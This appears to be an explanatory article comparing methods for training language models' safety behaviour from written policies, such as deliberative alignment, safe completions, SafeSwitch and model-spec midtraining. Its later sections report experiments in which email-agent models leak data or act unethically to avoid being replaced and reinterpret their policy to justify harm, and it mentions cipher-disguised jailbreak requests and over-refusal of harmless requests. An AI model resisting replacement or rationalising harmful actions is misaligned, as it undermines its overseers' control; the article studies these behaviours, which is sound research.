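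Suppose the policy on medicines lets a model explain what a drug does but not give advice on doses. If a user asks how often to take a new painkiller, the model might use its chain of thought to identify the question as one about doses, recall the rule against dosing advice, and decide to explain only what the painkiller does. Neither the policy nor any training example needs to name the drug. A model trained on refusals without any reasoning would have to infer the same distinction from the questions in its training examples.

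OpenAI compared its o1 model with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. O1 was better both at refusing disguised harmful requests and at answering harmless requests that look harmful. The comparison can't show how much the policy text contributed, because the finished models differ in many other ways. For example, o1 was a stronger reasoner than GPT-4o.

In the accompanying paper, the researchers also report ablations, experiments that remove parts of a method to see what each contributes. They conclude that supervised training on the chains of thought gives the model a strong starting point and that reinforcement learning then refines its reasoning about safety. The results suggest that both stages are useful, but they do not separate the effect of the policy from the effect of the reasoning, because the supervised stage teaches both together.

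In its announcement, OpenAI also reports strong generalization to safety situations unlike those in training, but it gives no figures for this and doesn't say whether any of the situations involved a new subject. Its main evidence concerns disguised requests, and its example is a request in a simple cipher that falls under an existing policy on illegal behaviour. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *On Deliberative Alignment* that people had designed the disguises in these tests for use against models without deliberative alignment. New disguises aimed at the chain of thought might work better.

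### Unsafe answers that resemble the original model's

In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) studied a version of deliberative alignment in which a reasoning model, the teacher, writes chains of thought from the policies, and a student model without reasoning training learns from them. They used seven teachers and six students, and the students ranged from 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters.

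The students still gave unsafe answers, even after reinforcement learning. When a student gave an unsafe answer to a request, its other answers to the same request were often safe, and for many of these requests more than half of eight samples were safe. The students had apparently learned to refuse such requests but did so inconsistently.

Pathmanathan and Huang compared each student with its original version to find where the unsafe answers came from. They measured how much training had changed the probabilities of each next token, and how similar the two versions' activations were at the end of the answer. Unsafe answers showed less change than safe ones, and they infer from this that the unsafe behaviour comes from the original model.

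That inference is plausible, since deliberative alignment doesn't remove knowledge. But the comparison would probably show some difference even if the inference were wrong. Safety training mainly teaches a model to refuse where it used to comply, so refusals should differ from the original model's behaviour more than compliant answers do. The measurements show where the remaining unsafe answers are, but not why training failed to change them.

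The researchers used this difference to select answers, sampling eight for each request and choosing the one whose activations were least similar to the original model's. On three safety benchmarks, this reduced successful attacks by 28%, 31% and 35% on average before reinforcement learning, and by 22%, 35% and 48% after it. Before reinforcement learning, it also lowered scores by about 8% on school mathematics and 11% on general knowledge.

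The choice of teacher also mattered, even with the same training requests and policies. Larger teachers wrote safer responses themselves but did not consistently produce safer students. The 14-billion-parameter student lost about half of its general performance after learning from a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher. The same policy text can therefore give quite different results, depending on which model writes the reasoning and which model learns from it.

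### Applying the policy to the answer

A refusal policy usually sorts requests into acceptable and unacceptable. This works badly when a student and an attacker would ask the same question, because whether the answer is acceptable depends on how much detail it gives. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI changed its training for GPT-5 so that graders apply the policy to the answer rather than to the request.

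Safe-completion training builds on deliberative alignment. In the supervised stage, the model learns to choose between a full answer, a general answer without practical detail, and a refusal that offers alternatives. In reinforcement learning, one grader scores how well the answer complies with the policy, $s$, and another scores how helpful it is, $h$, both from 0 to 1. The reward is their product:

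$$r = h \cdot s$$

Suppose someone asks for a dose that the policy doesn't allow the model to give. A complete answer might score $h = 1$ and $s = 0$, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal with $h = 0.1$ and $s = 1$ would get 0.1, and a response that explains how the drug works and suggests asking a pharmacist might get 0.6. Because the reward is the product of the two scores, a higher $h$ can also make up for a slightly lower $s$. An answer that breaks the policy slightly, with $h = 0.9$ and $s = 0.8$, would get 0.72, more than the fully compliant explanation.

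To test the method, OpenAI trained two models in a setup similar to that of o4-mini. They differed only in whether safety training used refusals or safe completions. OpenAI compared them on about 9,000 safety-related requests from ChatGPT users. The safe-completion model was safer on requests with both harmless and harmful uses, and about as safe as the refusal-trained model on clearly harmless and clearly malicious ones. Its safe answers were also more helpful, and for malicious requests the difference was more than one point on a four-point scale.

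Part of that last gain comes from the scale, which gives 1 point to a bare refusal and 3 to a response with concrete, acceptable alternatives, which the method trains models to offer. On malicious requests about illegal activity, the safe-completion model was slightly less safe than the refusal model, although Yuan and colleagues think the additional failures were mostly minor. This pattern would fit a reward that allows small violations in a helpful answer.

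OpenAI had also rewritten its policy on illegal activity. The old test was whether a request sought instructions for wrongdoing, and the new one is whether an answer would make wrongdoing materially easier. The safe-completion model would have had an advantage if it alone was trained on the new policy and the automatic graders also used that policy. Ratings from human reviewers who saw no policy provide a useful check. On 2,000 requests, they rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers as safe, compared with 87% for the refusal model. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful 53% of the time and the refusal model's 30% of the time.

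In the controlled test, the two models were equally safe on 620 requests related to biological risk, and the safe-completion model was about half a point more helpful.

The difference between OpenAI's released models was larger. GPT-5 Thinking was 9 percentage points safer than o3 on requests with both harmless and harmful uses, and 10 points safer on malicious ones. Among unsafe answers about biology, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's and 42.7% of o3's could have caused moderate or serious harm. These models also differ in design, training data and general ability, so the controlled pair gives a better estimate of what safe completion adds.

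Both models in the controlled pair presumably learned from written policies, since OpenAI had used deliberative alignment for its o-series. So the experiment compares two ways of applying a policy and doesn't show whether a policy works better than examples.

### Refusing on unfamiliar subjects

A rule about answers might cover a hazardous subject its writers never considered. OpenAI's revised test of whether an answer makes wrongdoing materially easier doesn't depend on a list of subjects. But in both deliberative alignment and safe completion, every training request has a category, which determines its policy text. A subject outside all the categories would have no policy of its own, so the model would have to extend a rule from another category. Yuan and colleagues tested requests from the kinds of category the policies cover, so their results don't show how often this would work.

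Han, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Activation as the Polar Star for Steering Unsafe LLM Behavior*, came closer to testing new subjects, using training examples without a written policy. Their system, SafeSwitch, adds two parts to a model. The first consists of small classifiers that read the model's activations and estimate two probabilities, that the request is harmful and that the model will comply:

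$$p_{\text{unsafe}} = p_{\text{harmful}} \times p_{\text{comply}}$$

If the product exceeds 0.5, SafeSwitch turns on the second part, a refusal head. For example, a request with a 90% chance of being harmful and a 70% chance of compliance scores 0.63, which turns the head on. The head is a set of extra weights in the final layer that makes words of refusal and explanation more likely. When it was on for every request, Llama 3.1 8B complied with only 2% of the harmful requests in one benchmark, but its score for handling harmless requests that look harmful fell from 73.5 to 36.5. With SafeSwitch, that score was 62.5.

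Han and colleagues trained the refusal head on requests from either SORRY-Bench or TrustLLM and tested it on both. SORRY-Bench covers 45 categories of harmful request, a wider range than TrustLLM's. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that Llama 3.1 8B complied with.

| Training data for the refusal head | SORRY-Bench | TrustLLM |
|---|---|---|
| No refusal head | 58.1 | 19.2 |
| SORRY-Bench | 13.3 | 8.9 |
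| TrustLLM | 29.6 | 9.9 |
| Both | 6.6 | 7.6 |

The refusal head trained on TrustLLM halved compliance on SORRY-Bench, but the head trained on SORRY-Bench did far better there and slightly better on TrustLLM too. Han and colleagues attribute this to SORRY-Bench's wider coverage. They did not compare sets of the same size, or remove categories from one benchmark while keeping everything else the same, so the difficulty or number of SORRY-Bench's examples could also have helped.

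The test is also easier than one on a new subject, because the two benchmarks probably share many kinds of harm. Han and colleagues describe limiting the training data for the refusal head, but not for the classifiers that turn it on. If SafeSwitch's classifiers were trained on both benchmarks, they could already have detected the supposedly unfamiliar requests, and the refusal head would only have had to produce the refusal.

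Recognising the harm was the harder part for some subjects. The classifiers were least accurate on environmental crimes, financial advice and the promotion of religion. Han and colleagues suggest that these topics may be uncommon in the model's original training text. They also found that the classifiers missed requests on topics they did not treat as sensitive. More examples of refusals would not fix that, because the refusal head stays off when the classifiers detect no harm.

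### Policy text, reasoning or additional training

Training from a written policy usually gives the model the policy's content, practice in reasoning about it, and more text to learn from, all at once. Several experiments help separate the effects of these three changes, but most don't measure refusals on hazardous subjects.

Some of the benefit depends on how well the reasoning in the examples suits the model. *STAR-1* (2025) is an open version of deliberative alignment with about 1,000 examples and a written policy for each of eight categories of harm. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 wrote the chains of thought in the examples. *Beyond SFT* (2025) compared STAR-1 with other sets of safety examples and found that only STAR-1 improved safety consistently across categories of harm. But the gains were larger in models derived from DeepSeek-R1, whose style of reasoning already matched the examples.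 The policies were the same for every model, so they can't explain that difference.

The type of training also matters. *PolicyAlign* (2026) compares supervised training with reinforcement learning guided by a written policy. In three models, the two methods led to almost the same average rates of harmful answers (5.62% and 5.61% in the smallest), but the policy-guided versions scored 3.5 to 5.6 points higher on general tests. That advantage may come from reinforcement learning rather than the policy, because *Beyond SFT* also found that reinforcement learning gave a better balance between safety and reasoning ability.

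The clearest evidence that the text of a policy itself affects what a model learns comes from Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*. They trained models on synthetic documents that explain a policy, then on demonstrations of the intended behaviour. In a simple test, the demonstrations expressed preferences among cheeses, such as cream cheese over Brie. One model was first trained on documents that explained these preferences as a liking for affordable things, and another on documents that explained them as a liking for American things.

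The first model came to prefer cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Both had the same demonstrations and the same kind of additional training, so the explanations must have caused the difference. Here, a description determined how a model extended its examples to subjects they left out. But the models learned preferences, which may spread across subjects more easily than a judgement about which biology questions are dangerous.

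Li and colleagues also tested whether models acting as a company's email agent would do something unethical, such as leaking data, to avoid being replaced. The demonstrations were short conversations, so the test situation was unfamiliar. The table gives the share of runs in which the models misbehaved.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 68% | 54% |
| Demonstrations with reasoning, based on deliberative alignment | 48% | 14% |
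| Documents explaining the policy, then demonstrations | 5% | 7% |

Training on documents alone or demonstrations alone worked much worse than training on both. Because the documents added 41 million tokens of training, the researchers also varied the number of demonstrations from 1,250 to 80,000 to see whether more of them would have the same effect. Models that had read the documents needed 10 to 60 times fewer demonstrations to reach the same performance. With 80,000 demonstrations that included reasoning, Qwen3-32B behaved well nearly all the time without the documents, so enough examples could replace the explanatory text on this test. The comparison used only the supervised stage of deliberative alignment, without the reinforcement learning that OpenAI adds.

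An experiment with more reinforcement learning found much less benefit. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, researchers trained a model the size of o4-mini on documents about AI systems that behave well or badly, then gave it training similar to a released product's. In ordinary conversations, both kinds of document improved the model's behaviour by a similar amount, so the benefit probably didn't come from their message. Neither kind made a measurable difference in tests of the model as an agent. OpenAI concludes that the later reinforcement learning outweighed the documents. But these were texts such as film outlines about AI, not explanations of a policy that the later training would reinforce, so the result doesn't directly contradict Li and colleagues'.

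A developer who writes a policy must decide whether to add more rules or explain the existing ones. Li and colleagues compared three policies with the same five core rules, using equal amounts of training text for each. One stated only the rules, another also explained the values behind them, and a third, as long as the second, divided them into many more specific rules. Both longer policies improved behaviour in the agent test. Trained on the rules alone, Qwen2.5-32B reinterpreted its own policy to justify a harmful action in 20% of cases. More specific rules lowered this to 12%, and explanations lowered it to 2%.
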